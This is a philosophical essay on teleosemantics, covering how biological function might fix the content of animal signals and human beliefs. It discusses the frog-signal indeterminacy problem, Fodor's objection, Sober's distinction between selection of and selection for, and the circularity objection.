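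But a desire can have a series of useful effects. Wanting food leads to movements of the arms and mouth, then to eating, then to nutrients in the blood and eventually to more descendants. Similarly, selection may have favoured sexual desire because it led to babies, but people often want sex without wanting babies. Papineau replies that we should look at a trait's *specific function*, the most immediate effect it is supposed to have at the level of analysis where it first appears as a single part. The heart helps to circulate oxygen, but if the oxygen doesn't circulate because the lungs have failed, the heart has still done its own job by pumping. Likewise, the thirst of the man with the diseased stomach has done its job once it has got water into his body. This gives a reason to exclude nutrients and descendants from the content of a desire for food, but it is less clear why the most immediate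 effect should be eating rather than the movements that come before it.

Explaining truth in terms of function also faces a more general objection. Alvin Plantinga and Tyler Burge have argued that evolution selects for practical benefits and not for truth, so a state could do what selection favoured it for and still be false. Papineau gives a hypothetical example in which most psychologically healthy people overestimate their social status, and this encourages them to be enterprising. If the belief "I have high status" is useful because the people who hold it have low status, the method seems to imply that the belief means "I have low status".

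Papineau answers that a trait can have two functions, as large earlobes might both improve hearing and regulate temperature. One function of the belief might be to boost self-esteem, but another is to guide people towards whatever they currently want. If I enter a popularity contest to win $100 because I think I have high status, I will get the money only if I am right. Papineau says that only the guiding function matters for content. This reply seems reasonable, but it means that biological benefit doesn't determine content by itself, because the theory also has to specify which benefits count.

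Papineau's early theory still has the locked-cupboard problem, because it requires true beliefs to *guarantee* success. Millikan's account doesn't need a guarantee, because it relies only on what explains the successes that actually occurred.

The two theories also differed in which animals they covered. Millikan's applies wherever there is a suitable sender and receiver, including inside a frog, whereas Papineau used to doubt that creatures without beliefs and desires had states with determinate contents. In 2016 he adopted a general account based on senders and receivers, in which a desire is one kind of receiver. A thirsty person's desire for water acts on their beliefs about where water is, and the desire's specific function sets the standard of success for those beliefs. An alarm call has content even when no desire is involved, as long as the system that responds to it has a function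 of its own.

### Beliefs that no ancestor had

Selection among genes can't explain most of what people think. As Papineau says, nobody has genes that evolved to make them want a new iPhone or believe that the Mets will win the World Series. He therefore needs other ways for a mental state to acquire a function.

Learning is a kind of selection that takes place within one lifetime. A person tends to keep a way of responding to the world if it brings rewards and to lose it if it doesn't, so a learned response can have the function of producing the effects that made it persist. Papineau suggests that concepts such as "table" might get their functions this way. Children also acquire ways of thinking from their parents without inheriting them genetically, and natural selection can favour these ways of thinking if people who have them leave more descendants.

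Other functions come from the mechanism that produced the state. A chameleon on a branch may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has been before. The colour still has the function of matching the branch, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching the chameleon's background. Millikan calls this a *derived* function, and the new bee dance has one too. On Papineau's view, a new human thought, such as his example "old tables make good toothpicks", gets its function, and therefore its truth condition, from the system that combines simple concepts into complex thoughts.

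The same idea could help with desires that seem to be counterexamples to Papineau's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the desire to bury a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, which has no history of selection, and the desire for sunny weather, which can't bring it about. These are much like the wish to be cremated, which Chandler used against Whyte. Papineau could say that the concepts of burying, sunshine and so on get their content from their roles in more basic beliefs and desires, and that we can then recombine them freely.

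Biological function is probably the right kind of measure of success, but the account is incomplete. The original theory gave content to whole beliefs, such as the belief that there is food in the fridge, rather than to the concepts in them. An earlier version of the Encyclopedia's article objects that Papineau needs a principled reason for treating some thoughts as wholes and others as combinations of parts. Millikan's account has less trouble here, because it treats every signal as a member of a system from the start. But although biologists can state the rule for the bee dance in a sentence, nobody can do anything similar for human thought.

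The receiver is also harder to find in a human brain than in a beehive. Artiga notes in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations* that brain mechanisms have many connections, that many representations have no direct link to perception or behaviour, and that information travels in several directions. Some philosophers doubt that we can pick out senders and receivers at all in such a network. Artiga replies that neuroscientists already debate a very similar question. On one hypothesis about how we recognise faces, the occipital face area detects a face and passes its results to the fusiform face area, which identifies whose it is. On another, the fusiform area first classifies the face roughly, and the occipital area then analyses the details. Some patients with damage to the occipital area can still tell that they are looking at a face, which is evidence against the first hypothesis.

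Artiga's example makes the search for senders and receivers seem less hopeless. But once we know which area receives a signal, Millikan's procedure also requires us to know which effects of that area's response explain why selection or learning favoured it, and we can't learn that from damage to the area that sends the signal.

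## Why several conditions can explain the same success

Even when we know what a receiver's response is for, more than one condition may explain why it succeeded in the past. In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) describes what happens after the simplified frog snaps at a dark speck. The speck it catches is an insect, and the frog that digests it is more likely to survive and breed.

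The usual candidates for the content of the frog's signal are "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing". Each belongs in a true explanation of why the frog's ancestors got a meal. These explanations are compatible because all three descriptions applied to the same object.

Whether a signal is mistaken depends on which candidate is its content. If a pellet sets off the signal, the signal is correct if it means "small dark moving thing" but mistaken if it means "fly" or "food". A poisonous fly would make the signal correct if it means "fly" but mistaken if it means "food". Karen Neander puts the candidates in order: the frog tracks small dark moving things in order to track flies, and it tracks flies in order to get food. Bergman (2021) explains in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* that Neander calls contents *low* if they are close to what sets off the signal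 and *high* if they are close to what makes the behaviour beneficial.

### Where the extra candidates come from

A theory suffers from *indeterminacy* if it fails to single out one content among several that fit the facts equally well. This can happen when one thing has several relevant properties. The small dark moving things in the frogs' past were usually flies, and flies were nutritious, so a frog that caught a small dark moving thing usually also caught a fly and something nutritious. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, calls this kind of indeterminacy *vertical*.

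Several conditions can also explain the same success because we can describe the same thing in more or less detail. "Insect" is less specific than "fly", and "food" is less specific than "food that isn't poisonous". Each added detail makes success more certain, but Neander shows the problem with adding them all, using the example of male hoverflies, which chase females. A chase contributed to later generations only if the female was fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs that hatched into fertile offspring. If the content of the male's internal state included all of this, he would misrepresent a perfectly good female whenever a bat was about to eat her.

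Finally, the candidates may be at different points in a causal chain. The fly reflects light, the light makes a pattern on the retina, and the pattern excites the nerve cells behind it. Flies caused enough of these patterns that we can explain the success of snapping by saying that the signal fired when the pattern was there. Artiga calls this *horizontal* indeterminacy, and argues that receiver-based theories can deal with it. Once the signal has fired and the tongue is on its way, whether the frog gets a meal depends on whether there is a fly within reach, and the pattern on its retina makes no further difference. Millikan's procedure picks out what made the response succeed, so it excludes the retinal pattern. But it doesn't help us choose between "fly" and "food", since the thing in front of the frog is both.

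Neuroscientists face the same difficulty with real brains. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes cells in the visual cortex that respond when a bright patch lies next to a darker one at a particular angle. Such a cell might represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects or a small piece of texture. Asking which information is useful for the animal's task may not settle the matter, because the answer depends on how we describe the task. The texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant if a rat's task is to get through the maze, but it may matter if the task is to find food and water, because it may show that the rat could climb out.

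### Fodor's argument

In 1990 Jerry Fodor used indeterminacy as an objection to teleosemantics as a whole. One frog might have a signal that means "fly" and another a signal that means "small dark moving thing". If all the small dark moving things around them are flies, the two frogs will snap on the same occasions, eat the same meals and leave the same number of descendants. Natural selection then can't favour one frog over the other, so it is hard to see how selection could have given the signal one meaning rather than the other.

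Martínez's *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* states this problem mathematically, using an imaginary creature called Democritus. A mechanism in its brain switches on whenever something orange and round is nearby, and only then. When the mechanism is on, Democritus grabs the thing and eats it. Most of the orange, round things in its environment are peaches, as they have been for generations, and eating peaches increases its fitness. This is partly why the mechanism spread through the population.

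We can treat the mechanism as a detector of any condition F we like, and then calculate how much it contributes to fitness on an average occasion:

P(F) × [P(on | F) × w(on | F) + P(off | F) × w(off | F)]
+ P(not F) × [P(on | not F) × w(on | not F) + P(off | not F) × w(off | not F)]

Here P(on | F) is the probability that the mechanism is on when F holds, and w(on | F) is the average effect on fitness when the mechanism is on and F holds. The other terms are defined in the same way. The first line covers the mechanism's hits and misses, and the second covers its false alarms and correct rejections.

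To see what happens when we change F, suppose that Democritus comes across ten orange round things in every hundred occasions. Seven are healthy peaches, which add 12 units of fitness each. One is a poisonous peach, which reduces fitness by 4 units, and two are not peaches and reduce it by 5 units each. For simplicity, suppose also that every peach is orange and round, and that fitness doesn't change when the mechanism is off.

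| What the mechanism detects | Correct signals out of ten | Average gain from a correct signal | Total loss from false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange round things | 10 | 7 | 0 | 70 |
| Peaches | 8 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Peaches that aren't poisonous | 7 | 12 | 14 | 70 |

The total is the same in every row because Democritus does the same things and eats the same meals. Changing F only changes which of these meals we count as hits and which as false alarms. Martínez proves the general result for peaches and orange round things, showing that the mechanism contributes exactly as much to fitness under one description as under the other. As we move from low contents to high ones in the table, the signal is correct less often, but a correct signal is worth more. Selection depends on the total, so it gives us no reason to prefer low or high contents.

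A more extreme version of Fodor's argument uses rival contents that include things no frog ever benefited from. The frogs' past successes are consistent with the content "fly or pellet", and even with "fly until the year 2100 and pellet after that". Bergman compares this with a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. However a person has used a word so far, endless rules for its future use fit everything they have said. If nothing excluded the rival rules, words would have no meaning.

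Millikan replies that the content has to explain the past successes, not merely be consistent with them, and no pellet ever helped to explain why a frog was well fed. Bergman finds this convincing, but later adds that someone could still describe the frogs' history in terms of "flies until 2100 and pellets after that", and use this odd category in the explanation. To exclude it, we need to distinguish natural categories from artificial ones. This doesn't seem to be a special weakness of teleosemantics, because anyone who generalises from past cases to future ones needs the same distinction. But "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" are all reasonably natural, so the distinction doesn't help us choose among them.

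### Selection of and selection for

The most common reply to Fodor uses a distinction that the philosopher Elliott Sober drew in 1984. He illustrated it with a cylindrical toy that has three levels. The floors between the levels have holes, and the holes in the upper floor are larger. Small red balls, medium-sized blue balls and large yellow balls start at the top. After a good shake, the red balls are at the bottom, the blue ones are in the middle and the yellow ones are still at the top.

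The toy has selected balls that are both small and red, so there has been selection *of* small balls and selection *of* red balls. But there has only been selection *for* smallness, because the balls fell through the holes because of their size, whatever their colour. A large red ball would have stayed at the top, and a small green one would have dropped to the bottom. So selection can be for one property and not the other even when the two always occur together, provided that only one of them affects the outcome.

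Many defenders of teleosemantics have applied this test to the frog. They say frogs would never have evolved to snap at small dark moving things if those things had not been flies, and would have evolved to snap at red triangles if flies had looked like red triangles. They conclude that frogs were selected for catching flies, and that the signal means "fly".

Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, points out that philosophers have used this argument to reach different conclusions about what the frog's signal means. Kim Sterelny concluded that it means "fly". Millikan concluded that it means "food", because if flies had not been food, frogs would have evolved to catch something else that was. In 1995 Goode and Griffiths took the argument further. If food had not increased the frogs' fitness, they would have evolved to catch whatever did, so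 the signal should mean "something that increases fitness". The same reasoning applies to any signal that natural selection has shaped, so the frog's signal, the vervet's eagle call and the honeybee's dance would all have the same content, which is absurd.

Goode and Griffiths blamed the absurd result on comparing properties at different levels of explanation. A polar bear's coat is both warm and heavy, and it makes sense to ask which of these selection favoured. Selection favoured warmth, since a light coat would have been just as good if it had kept the bear warm. But it makes no sense to ask whether selection favoured warmth or the increase in fitness, because keeping the bear warm is how the coat increases fitness. On their view, we don't have to choose one content for the frog's signal. A neuroanatomist can say it represents small dark moving things, an ecologist can say it represents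 flies, and a population geneticist can say it represents things that increase fitness.

Artiga objects that this makes the content depend on the biologist's purposes, when teleosemantics is meant to explain it as a natural fact about the frog. The comparison with levels doesn't work either. Goode and Griffiths have in mind pairs of properties such as being red and being coloured. We can't use Sober's test on these, because nothing can be red without being coloured. But a coat can be warm without increasing fitness, and an insect can be a fly without being food, so we can at least use the test on those pairs.

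Artiga's own diagnosis is simpler, and I think it is right about where the argument fails.

 

Sober's test separates the properties that affected an outcome from the ones that didn't. Colour made no difference to where the balls ended up, but being dark, being a fly and being nutritious all made a difference to the frogs. If the flies had lacked any of these properties and the frogs had stayed the same, the frogs would have starved, either because they didn't notice the flies or because they got no nutrition from eating them. Defenders of the argument can get a different result only by imagining that the frogs evolve a different detector, whereas Sober's test changes the balls and keeps the toy the same.

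The altered test also makes content depend on facts that seem irrelevant. Suppose flies are nutritious because they contain a certain protein, and we want to know whether the signal means "fly" or "source of this protein". We would have to ask what would have happened if flies had contained something else. Frogs might have switched to other animals that had the protein. Or, if those animals were too fast or too big, frogs might have kept eating flies and learned to digest whatever was in them. The meaning of an actual frog's signal would then depend on how difficult it would have been to catch some other animal, which is hard to believe.

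Sober's distinction therefore answers only part of Fodor's argument. It lets us ignore properties that merely accompanied the flies, but it doesn't let us choose between properties that all helped the frogs survive.

### Three repairs, tried on Democritus

Millikan chooses between the conditions by looking for the *most proximate Normal explanation* of the receiver's success. This is the least detailed explanation that still shows, without gaps, how the receiver performed its function, and it relies on conditions that were the same in as many past cases as possible. Grabbing round orange things was useful to Democritus's ancestors because those things were usually nutritious. The explanation doesn't need to mention that they were peaches, or their colour, which didn't matter once they were in the stomach, so on this account Democritus's signal means "food".

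Martínez argues that the rule doesn't limit the content to "food". When grabbing succeeded, the food was also not poisonous, and no predator was close enough to interrupt the meal. These conditions held as uniformly as the presence of food did, so they seem to belong in the explanation too. The content then shifts from "food" to something like "something good for digestive systems here". Millikan has tried to prevent this shift by adding a condition on what the sender can detect, but Martínez doubts that the condition excludes enough.

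Artiga accepts that ordinary standards for causal explanation can rule out some conditions, including constant gravity. A defender might say that they also rule out the absence of poison, because it didn't cause the success and was only the absence of something that would have prevented it. But being nutritious, being small and containing certain proteins were all causes of the success, so the explanation still leaves several candidates. Papineau's idea of a specific function, which limits each mechanism to its own job, has a similar problem. Papineau concludes that the frog's signal represents a flying insect. Bergman asks why the job is to catch flying insects and not flying insects that aren't poisonous, given that the frog has no other mechanism for avoiding poison.

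Martínez's own solution is to stop trying to choose one property from the list and ask why the properties on it go together. In Democritus's environment, orange round things went on being nutritious for generation after generation because peaches grow into trees that produce more peaches. This fits a theory of natural kinds that the philosopher Richard Boyd developed, in which a kind is a *homeostatic property cluster*. This is a group of properties that tend to occur together because some causal mechanism keeps them together. Martínez finds the content in three steps:

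1. Start with the properties that explain why selection favoured the signal, such as being orange and round and being nutritious.
2. Find the mechanism that kept these properties together.
3. Add all the other properties that the same mechanism keeps together with them.

For Democritus, the mechanism is the reproduction of peaches, and the full cluster includes being food, not being poisonous and having a certain kind of DNA. English speakers call things with this cluster of properties "peaches", so the signal means "peach". If an experimenter shows Democritus a cardboard orange, the signal will be false. It doesn't matter much which properties we start with, because different starting points should lead to the same cluster.

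In the second step, more than one mechanism may keep the properties together. If the whole Earth were a single self-regulating system, for instance, it would keep peaches together with the planet's iron core. Martínez therefore chooses the most specialised mechanism, the one whose cluster is contained in the cluster of every other mechanism that keeps those properties together.

Artiga raises two objections to Martínez's account. First, Martínez begins with everything the signal has the function of indicating, which includes the pattern of light on the retina. Without appealing to the receiver, Martínez cannot exclude this pattern, and the cluster that includes it may not be "peach" or anything else we have a word for. Second, animals may represent things that aren't clusters of this kind, such as redness. Martínez must either show that these are clusters after all or explain separately how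 animals represent them.

Artiga tries to combine the strengths of both theories. We first use Millikan's procedure to list the properties that explain the receiver's success, which rules out the pattern on the retina. We then choose the property on the list that best explains why the others occur together, mainly by counting how many of the others each property explains. For example, cystic fibrosis helps to explain both inflamed lungs and infertility in men, but neither of these explains the other or the cystic fibrosis.

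For Democritus, this rule again gives "peach". That something is a peach explains why it is orange, round and nutritious, whereas being orange and being nutritious don't explain each other. The rule also works for things that may not be clusters in Boyd's sense. Honeybees collect water and evaporate it to cool their nests. Being water explains why the stuff is liquid, why it evaporates and why it cools the nest, so the bees represent it as water. If redness is the only property on the list, the rule selects redness.

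The rule is less decisive for animals with a varied diet. Artiga discusses dragonflies, which have neurons that respond to small moving targets and guide them to their prey with about 95 per cent success. The signal from these neurons would mean "mosquito" if dragonflies ate only mosquitoes, but they also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects, and being a mosquito doesn't explain why anything is an aphid. So the signal means "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper", and so on, which Artiga thinks we can roughly translate as "bug". The same would be true of real frogs, which also eat things other than flies.

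Martínez and Artiga both face another difficulty. Suppose that Democritus finds the first apricot ever to grow in the area, grabs it and eats it. Apricots are orange, round and nutritious. If the signal means "peach", it is false, even though the apricot fed Democritus just as peaches always did. A false signal can lead to success by luck, as when the thirsty monkey found a pool on the way to the dried-up stream, but this case doesn't look like luck. It is more natural to say that the signal means "food" and is true, and working back from success seems to support that reading.

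### Is the choice ad hoc?

In 2001 the philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies argued that teleosemantics can't avoid this kind of trouble. The conditions that explain a mechanism's past success typically outnumber the things its signals are about, so a defender of the theory has to favour some conditions and ignore the rest to get the right content. But the theory of natural selection gives no basis for choosing among them, so the choice is *ad hoc*, justified only by the fact that it gives the desired result. Teleosemantics would then lose its main attraction, which was that it explained meaning using only ordinary biology.

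Martínez and Artiga both proposed their repairs after this objection. Neither repair is ad hoc in the crudest sense, because each is a general rule rather than one invented for a single animal. Artiga also gives independent reasons for the extra step, one of which is that the property it selects helps to explain behaviour. Toads snap at small pieces of cardboard, and we can explain this by saying that they falsely represent a fly, because being a fly is the property that connects the moving shadow, the thing the tongue can catch and the nutrients.

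Martínez and Artiga both test their rules partly by whether the resulting contents seem plausible. Martínez calls it an *adequacy problem* when a theory gives a content that our intuitions rule out. This is a reasonable test if we have firm intuitions about the right answer, but people's intuitions about frogs differ. *How Frogs See the World* proposes that we instead ask which contents fit the best scientific explanations of animal behaviour. That would be an improvement, but it will settle which content is right only if those explanations agree on a single one.

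### Accepting more than one content

People who agree about the frog's anatomy, behaviour and evolutionary history still disagree about whether its signal means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". They have made little progress towards agreement, and Withrington (2024) recently returned to the question in *Frogs recognize prey*. Bergman thinks there may be no single correct answer, and argues that this best explains the continuing disagreement. Nobody thinks the signal represents distant helicopters, however, so the disagreement has limits, which are roughly those that teleosemantics predicts.

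On this view, the disagreement persists because we expect content both to make sense of behaviour and to reflect what the animal can tell apart. Snapping makes most sense if the frog represents food, so the first expectation favours high contents. The second favours low ones, because the frog can't tell a fly from a pellet. Bergman sees no neutral way to decide which expectation is more important.

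Bergman proposes that the frog's signal has several contents at once, rather than one long content, such as "small, dark, nutritious fly", that would be false if any part of it were false. When a frog snaps at a pellet, the signal is correct as a report of a small dark moving thing and incorrect as a report of food. This case matches the ancestral successes in the first respect but not the second. Unlike Goode and Griffiths, Bergman holds that the biologist's interests affect only which of these contents is worth mentioning, not which ones the signal has.

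Bergman argues that a signal with several meanings can still be useful, just as vague words such as "bald" are. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, but we still communicate perfectly well with the word because it clearly doesn't apply to someone with a full head of hair. Similarly, a talking frog that heard a sentence indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small dark moving thing over there" would still know what to do.

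In 2024 Bergman gave up part of this argument. If "tall" were indeterminate in the same way as the frog's signal, it would have a definite set of exact meanings, such as "at least 179.9 cm" and "at least 180.0 cm". But a sharp boundary would then separate the heights in the set from those outside it, and vague words don't seem to have sharp boundaries anywhere. Bergman now thinks that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon, and that the case for several contents has to be made without it.

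That case depends on whether several contents can do what we want one content to do. Each of the frog's contents sets a standard that the signal can fail to meet, so the signal can still misrepresent, although misrepresentation becomes a matter of degree. Each also specifies something that the signal makes more probable and that helps explain why the frog snaps. The main drawback is that we can no longer simply ask whether the signal is true. Bergman suggests that a signal may be correct without being true, but admits that we would then have to explain how we manage to call anything true. The list of contents may also include the image on the retina, which almost nobody considers plausible. Bergman leaves open whether to accept this or to exclude it on principled grounds. If we exclude it, Davies can ask why, although an appeal to the receiver is probably a good enough answer.

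The more serious worry is that human beliefs would turn out to be indeterminate too. Maria's belief that there are biscuits in the cupboard is surely not also a belief about whatever light pattern made her think so. Bergman answers that beliefs have many causes and many uses, whereas the frog's signal has roughly one of each. Learning also counts against low contents such as "small dark moving thing". Suppose that a frog could learn to ignore small dark things that follow the pop of an air gun. If its signal meant "small dark moving thing", the frog would now be failing to report things that were there, and we would have to say that it had learned to make mistakes. It is more natural to say that the signal meant something like "fly" or "food" all along and that the frog has become better at recognising them.

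If an internal state has many uses, that counts against contents that are too high. The frog's signal only leads to a snap, so anything that a successful snap requires is a candidate for its content. A belief can combine with other beliefs and desires to produce many different actions, and far fewer conditions are required by every one of these actions. This argument resembles Whyte's method of comparing actions, but Bergman doesn't claim that a true belief guarantees success.

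Neither half of the argument is conclusive. Bergman acknowledges that the content of the frog's signal might instead change from one list of triggers to another as the frog learns. Martínez has raised a problem about beliefs that nobody could successfully act on, such as the belief that there is food inside an erupting volcano. No past success resembles finding food there, so it is unclear how the history of selection could determine what such a belief means. Bergman is optimistic that teleosemantics can answer this, but has not yet published an answer.

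## Whether the causes of a signal must also count

Both "fly" and "food" were candidates for the content of the frog's signal because teleosemantics works back from the receiver's success, and both conditions contributed to it. An obvious way to narrow the choice is to ask what makes the sender produce the signal. Millikan seemed to rule this out in a 1989 passage quoted in *The Role of Information in Evolutionary Biology*, writing that a good look at the receiver ought to be enough to determine a signal's content, and that whatever the signal naturally indicates "drops out as entirely irrelevant". Readers have understandably taken Millikan to hold that content depends only on the receiver, but Millikan denies this.

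Critics have given two reasons for also counting a signal's causes. First, a meaning based on outcomes can end up unconnected to anything the animal can detect. Second, if success defines meaning, we apparently can't explain an animal's success by saying that the animal was right.

### The kimu on the red hill

Withrington's *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* retells a story that the philosopher Paul Pietroski invented in 1992 about an animal called the kimu. Red things attract kimus, and there is something red at the top of a hill where their predators, the snorfs, don't go. Kimus that like red climb the hill and survive, so the liking has spread, even though no kimu can tell a snorf from anything else.

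When a kimu sees red, an inner state sends it up the hill. Climbing the hill was good for kimus because there were no snorfs at the top, so if we work back from success, the state means "no snorfs there". Pietroski objected that all the evidence from a kimu's behaviour would count against this reading. A kimu wouldn't react to a snorf standing next to it, and it would presumably walk through a crowd of snorfs to reach a red blanket.

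The candidate meanings of the frog's signal, "small dark moving thing", "fly" and "food", all describe the object that set the signal off, whereas the absence of snorfs isn't a property of the red thing. The snorf case is invented, but it has real parallels. Withrington points out that many animals avoid predators by living where predators are scarce, and that ethologists, who study animal behaviour, explain this without supposing that the animals recognise predators or notice their absence.

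Millikan accepted in 2000 that kimus represent the hill as free of snorfs, and saw no problem with it. If snorfs moved to the hilltop, the kimus would keep climbing and the snorfs would eat them. Millikan's view has some merit because it lets us explain what went wrong by saying that the kimus' inner states had become false. But we could equally say that the kimus still saw red things perfectly well and that their habit of approaching red things had become dangerous.

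But Millikan rejects some results of this kind, such as the claim that the signal in Neander's male hoverfly means something like "fertile female that nothing is about to eat". Millikan replied that the male could represent fertility only if it were sensitive to "recurrent natural signs" of fertility, and it has no such signs to use. Withrington answers that by "sensitive" Millikan means only that the male's signal goes together with fertility, as it did on the occasions that mattered for selection.

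Millikan could try to separate the two cases by pointing out that red things distinguish safe places from dangerous ones, while nothing the male hoverfly sees distinguishes fertile females from infertile ones. This seems a real difference, but a simple correlation doesn't capture it, because a fertile female is still more likely to be nearby when the male's signal occurs than when it doesn't.

Papineau's idea of a specific function suggests another reply. If the inner state's specific function is only to get the kimu to the red thing, then it needs only a red thing to succeed, and it means "red". But the same reasoning would apparently make the frog's signal mean "small thing within reach", and Papineau wants it to mean a flying insect.

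### Neander's toads

In Neander's own theory, *informational teleosemantics*, meaning still depends on selected-effect functions, but on those of the sender. A state means C if it has the function of being a response to C. On this theory, the kimu's state means "red" because selection favoured a mechanism that produced it in response to red things.

The main example, described in *Seeing Past Causes* (Collier 2018), is a group of cells in the toad's brain called T5.2 cells. They fire when something wormlike crosses the toad's visual field and then trigger the movements that catch prey. Three classes of cell in the retina send information to two further groups of cells, one of which excites the T5.2 cells while the other inhibits them. The balance between the two makes the T5.2 cells respond to wormlike things. Toads benefited from this because wormlike things were prey often enough.

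The cells also fire at a distasteful red earthworm that toads don't eat. Neander's theory implies that this isn't a mistake, because the cells have the function of responding to wormlike things and a red earthworm is one. The theory still allows for misrepresentation, so it avoids the problem that defeated the simple causal theory. If an experimenter makes the cells fire with an electrode, they aren't responding to anything wormlike, so the signal is false.

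A pattern on the toad's retina also causes the cells to fire, so Neander needs a further rule to explain why the signal isn't about the pattern. The receiver's success could have supplied this rule, but Neander's theory doesn't start from the receiver.

Collier's main objection is that "wormlike thing" doesn't explain why the toad lunges. Collier draws on an argument by the philosopher Carolyn Price, who holds that an explanation of behaviour in terms of content should show why the behaviour was appropriate. If someone looks at a barometer and picks up an umbrella, we explain this by supposing that they think it will rain, because picking up an umbrella makes sense if it is going to rain. A belief about the position of the needle wouldn't make sense of it. Similarly, catching movements are appropriate when there is prey about, and the mere presence of something wormlike doesn't make them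 so.

Collier accepts that "wormlike thing" is the right content for explaining how the toad's visual system processes what it receives, but thinks "prey" is the right content for explaining what the processing is for. To get both, Collier replaces causing with covarying, so that a state means whatever it has the function of varying with. Neander counts it as an advantage of the causal theory that it gives only one content, while Collier thinks a theory needs both.

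The umbrella example is less helpful than it looks, because a person can have separate beliefs about the barometer and the rain, either of which could be false while the other was true, whereas the toad has only one state. The example may show that we would like that state to have a content that makes sense of the lunge, but we would need a further argument to conclude that it does.

### The charge of circularity

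In 1996 Peter Godfrey-Smith raised a different problem, which doesn't depend on what animals can detect. Suppose a vervet hears the eagle call, looks up and escapes. If the call means whatever must be the case for looking up to succeed, then the natural explanation, that looking up succeeded because the call was true, seems to mean only that it succeeded because the condition for its success held. The doctor in Molière's play gives a similar explanation when he says that a drug sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

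Artiga sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Teleosemantics explains what it is to have a true belief by appealing to the successful behaviour that beliefs prompt.
2. If successful behaviour explains what it is to have a true belief, then having a true belief can't explain successful behaviour.
3. Having true beliefs does help to explain successful behaviour.
4. Therefore teleosemantics is false.

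It would be odd for a defender of teleosemantics to reject the third step and say that truth explains nothing, because defenders have put so much effort into working out what makes beliefs true or false.

Shea, who developed the objection in 2007, didn't think such explanations were completely empty. If we learn that the monkey's call was true, we can rule out that it escaped by luck or because another animal intervened. But we learn only that this case fits a pattern, not why acting on true calls leads to success. Shea thought it didn't help that Millikan's definition mentions only past successes, because the pattern is the same.

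Shea's remedy was to keep the success condition and add a requirement about the signal's connection with the world. A signal R must carry *correlational information* about the condition C, which means that

chance(C | R) > chance(C | no R)

within some region and period, and for a common natural reason, often a causal one. The evolutionary explanation of why the signalling system exists must also mention that R carried this information.

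The requirement is weak. Suppose an eagle is nearby during one in 100 vervet calls, but at only one in 10,000 moments without a call (the numbers are invented). An eagle is then 100 times more likely during a call, so the call carries information about eagles even though 99 in 100 calls are false alarms. If vervets called at random, an eagle would be equally likely with or without a call, and the call wouldn't mean "eagle", however useful it was to look up when an eagle happened to be there.

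Collier's example of imaginary toads supports some requirement of this kind. The toads always have prey within reach and flick out their tongues at random. Every flick is appropriate, because there is prey to catch, but it would be strange to say that anything in these toads represents prey.

Since we can define a correlation without mentioning success, Shea thought that truth could now help to explain success without circularity. Artiga doubts that such a weak connection is enough for this. Female *Photinus* fireflies flash to attract males, and predatory *Photuris versicolor* fireflies copy the flash and eat the males that come. When a *Photinus* male sees the flash, its brain state raises the probability that a willing female is nearby, but also that a predator is. It is hard to see how carrying information about both could explain why the male succeeds.

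Artiga also objects that the information a signal carries can't explain why true signals lead to success. The information depends on how often signals of that type occur with the condition, so a false signal carries exactly the same information as a true one. The objection seems right for any single occasion. But Shea could reply that the correlation explains another fact about success, which is that monkeys that look up when they hear a call do better over time than monkeys that look up at random.

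Bee dances are another problem for Shea's requirement that a signal carry information about what it represents. A new dance that sends the other bees to a place without nectar seems clearly false. Yet the requirement would give it no meaning, because the dance has never occurred together with nectar at that place and so carries no information about nectar there. Shea might apply the requirement to the whole set of dances and the rule that governs them, but the 2007 version applies it to every signal in the set.

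### Whether there is a circle at all

Artiga thinks Millikan's theory never needed the remedy, because the meaning of a call depends on what happened to the monkeys' ancestors, not on today's escape. Biologists similarly distinguish adaptive traits, which help animals now, from adaptations, which helped their ancestors. An elephant's tusks are an adaptation, but poachers have made them a disadvantage. "It survived because it had an adaptive trait" tells us very little, since an adaptive trait is by definition one that helps now, but "it survived because it had an adaptation" isn't trivial, because an adaptation may have stopped helping. Appealing to a dormitive virtue is like giving the first explanation, and Artiga argues that appealing to meaning is like giving the second.

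What makes a call true is also different from what gives it its meaning. Past successes gave the call the meaning "eagle", but this particular call is true because there is an eagle overhead. When we call a bee dance with new content true, we can't simply mean that it fits the pattern of earlier dances with that content, because there haven't been any.

These replies seem to rebut the strict charge of circularity against Millikan, but not against success semantics, which doesn't draw this distinction between past and present. They do less to answer Shea's complaint that the explanation is thin, because we still don't know why being right helped.

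*Representational Content and the Keys to Success* responds to the objection by arguing that attributing content can explain success, but only if the definition of content includes a link to success. The kimu shows why this might be true. Saying that a kimu survived because it correctly represented something red doesn't explain its survival, since redness doesn't keep snorfs away. Saying that it correctly represented the hill as free of snorfs does explain it, because the absence of snorfs is what kept the kimu alive, but this content doesn't match what the kimu can detect.

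*Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* raises a related difficulty for causal theories. The philosopher Philip Kitcher had argued that causal links between our representations and the world give us a deeper explanation of why we so often get what we want. The paper replies that these links are irrelevant to practical success. A traveller with a true belief about where the station is will get there in the same way whatever gave the belief its content. Causes may still be relevant to the separate question of why the traveller's beliefs about stations are so often true.

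### Why a correlation doesn't stop the drift

Shea's requirement was meant to deal with circularity, and it does little to solve the problem of the kimu. Red things correlate with the absence of snorfs, and this is no coincidence if snorfs keep away from the hill. The kimu's state therefore carries information about the absence of snorfs, so it can still mean "no snorfs there".

Shea (2024), in *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?*, gives an example with the same feature. In one species of finch, red-headed birds fight for nesting holes and black-headed birds give way. Shea supposes that a red-headed finch has one inner state that correlates with the presence of another finch of its species and a second that correlates with a good nest site, and that the two together make it attack. Attacking is worthwhile only if the other finch is passive. Shea concludes that the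 first state means "passive finch here", even though the example introduced it only as correlating with the presence of a finch of that species.

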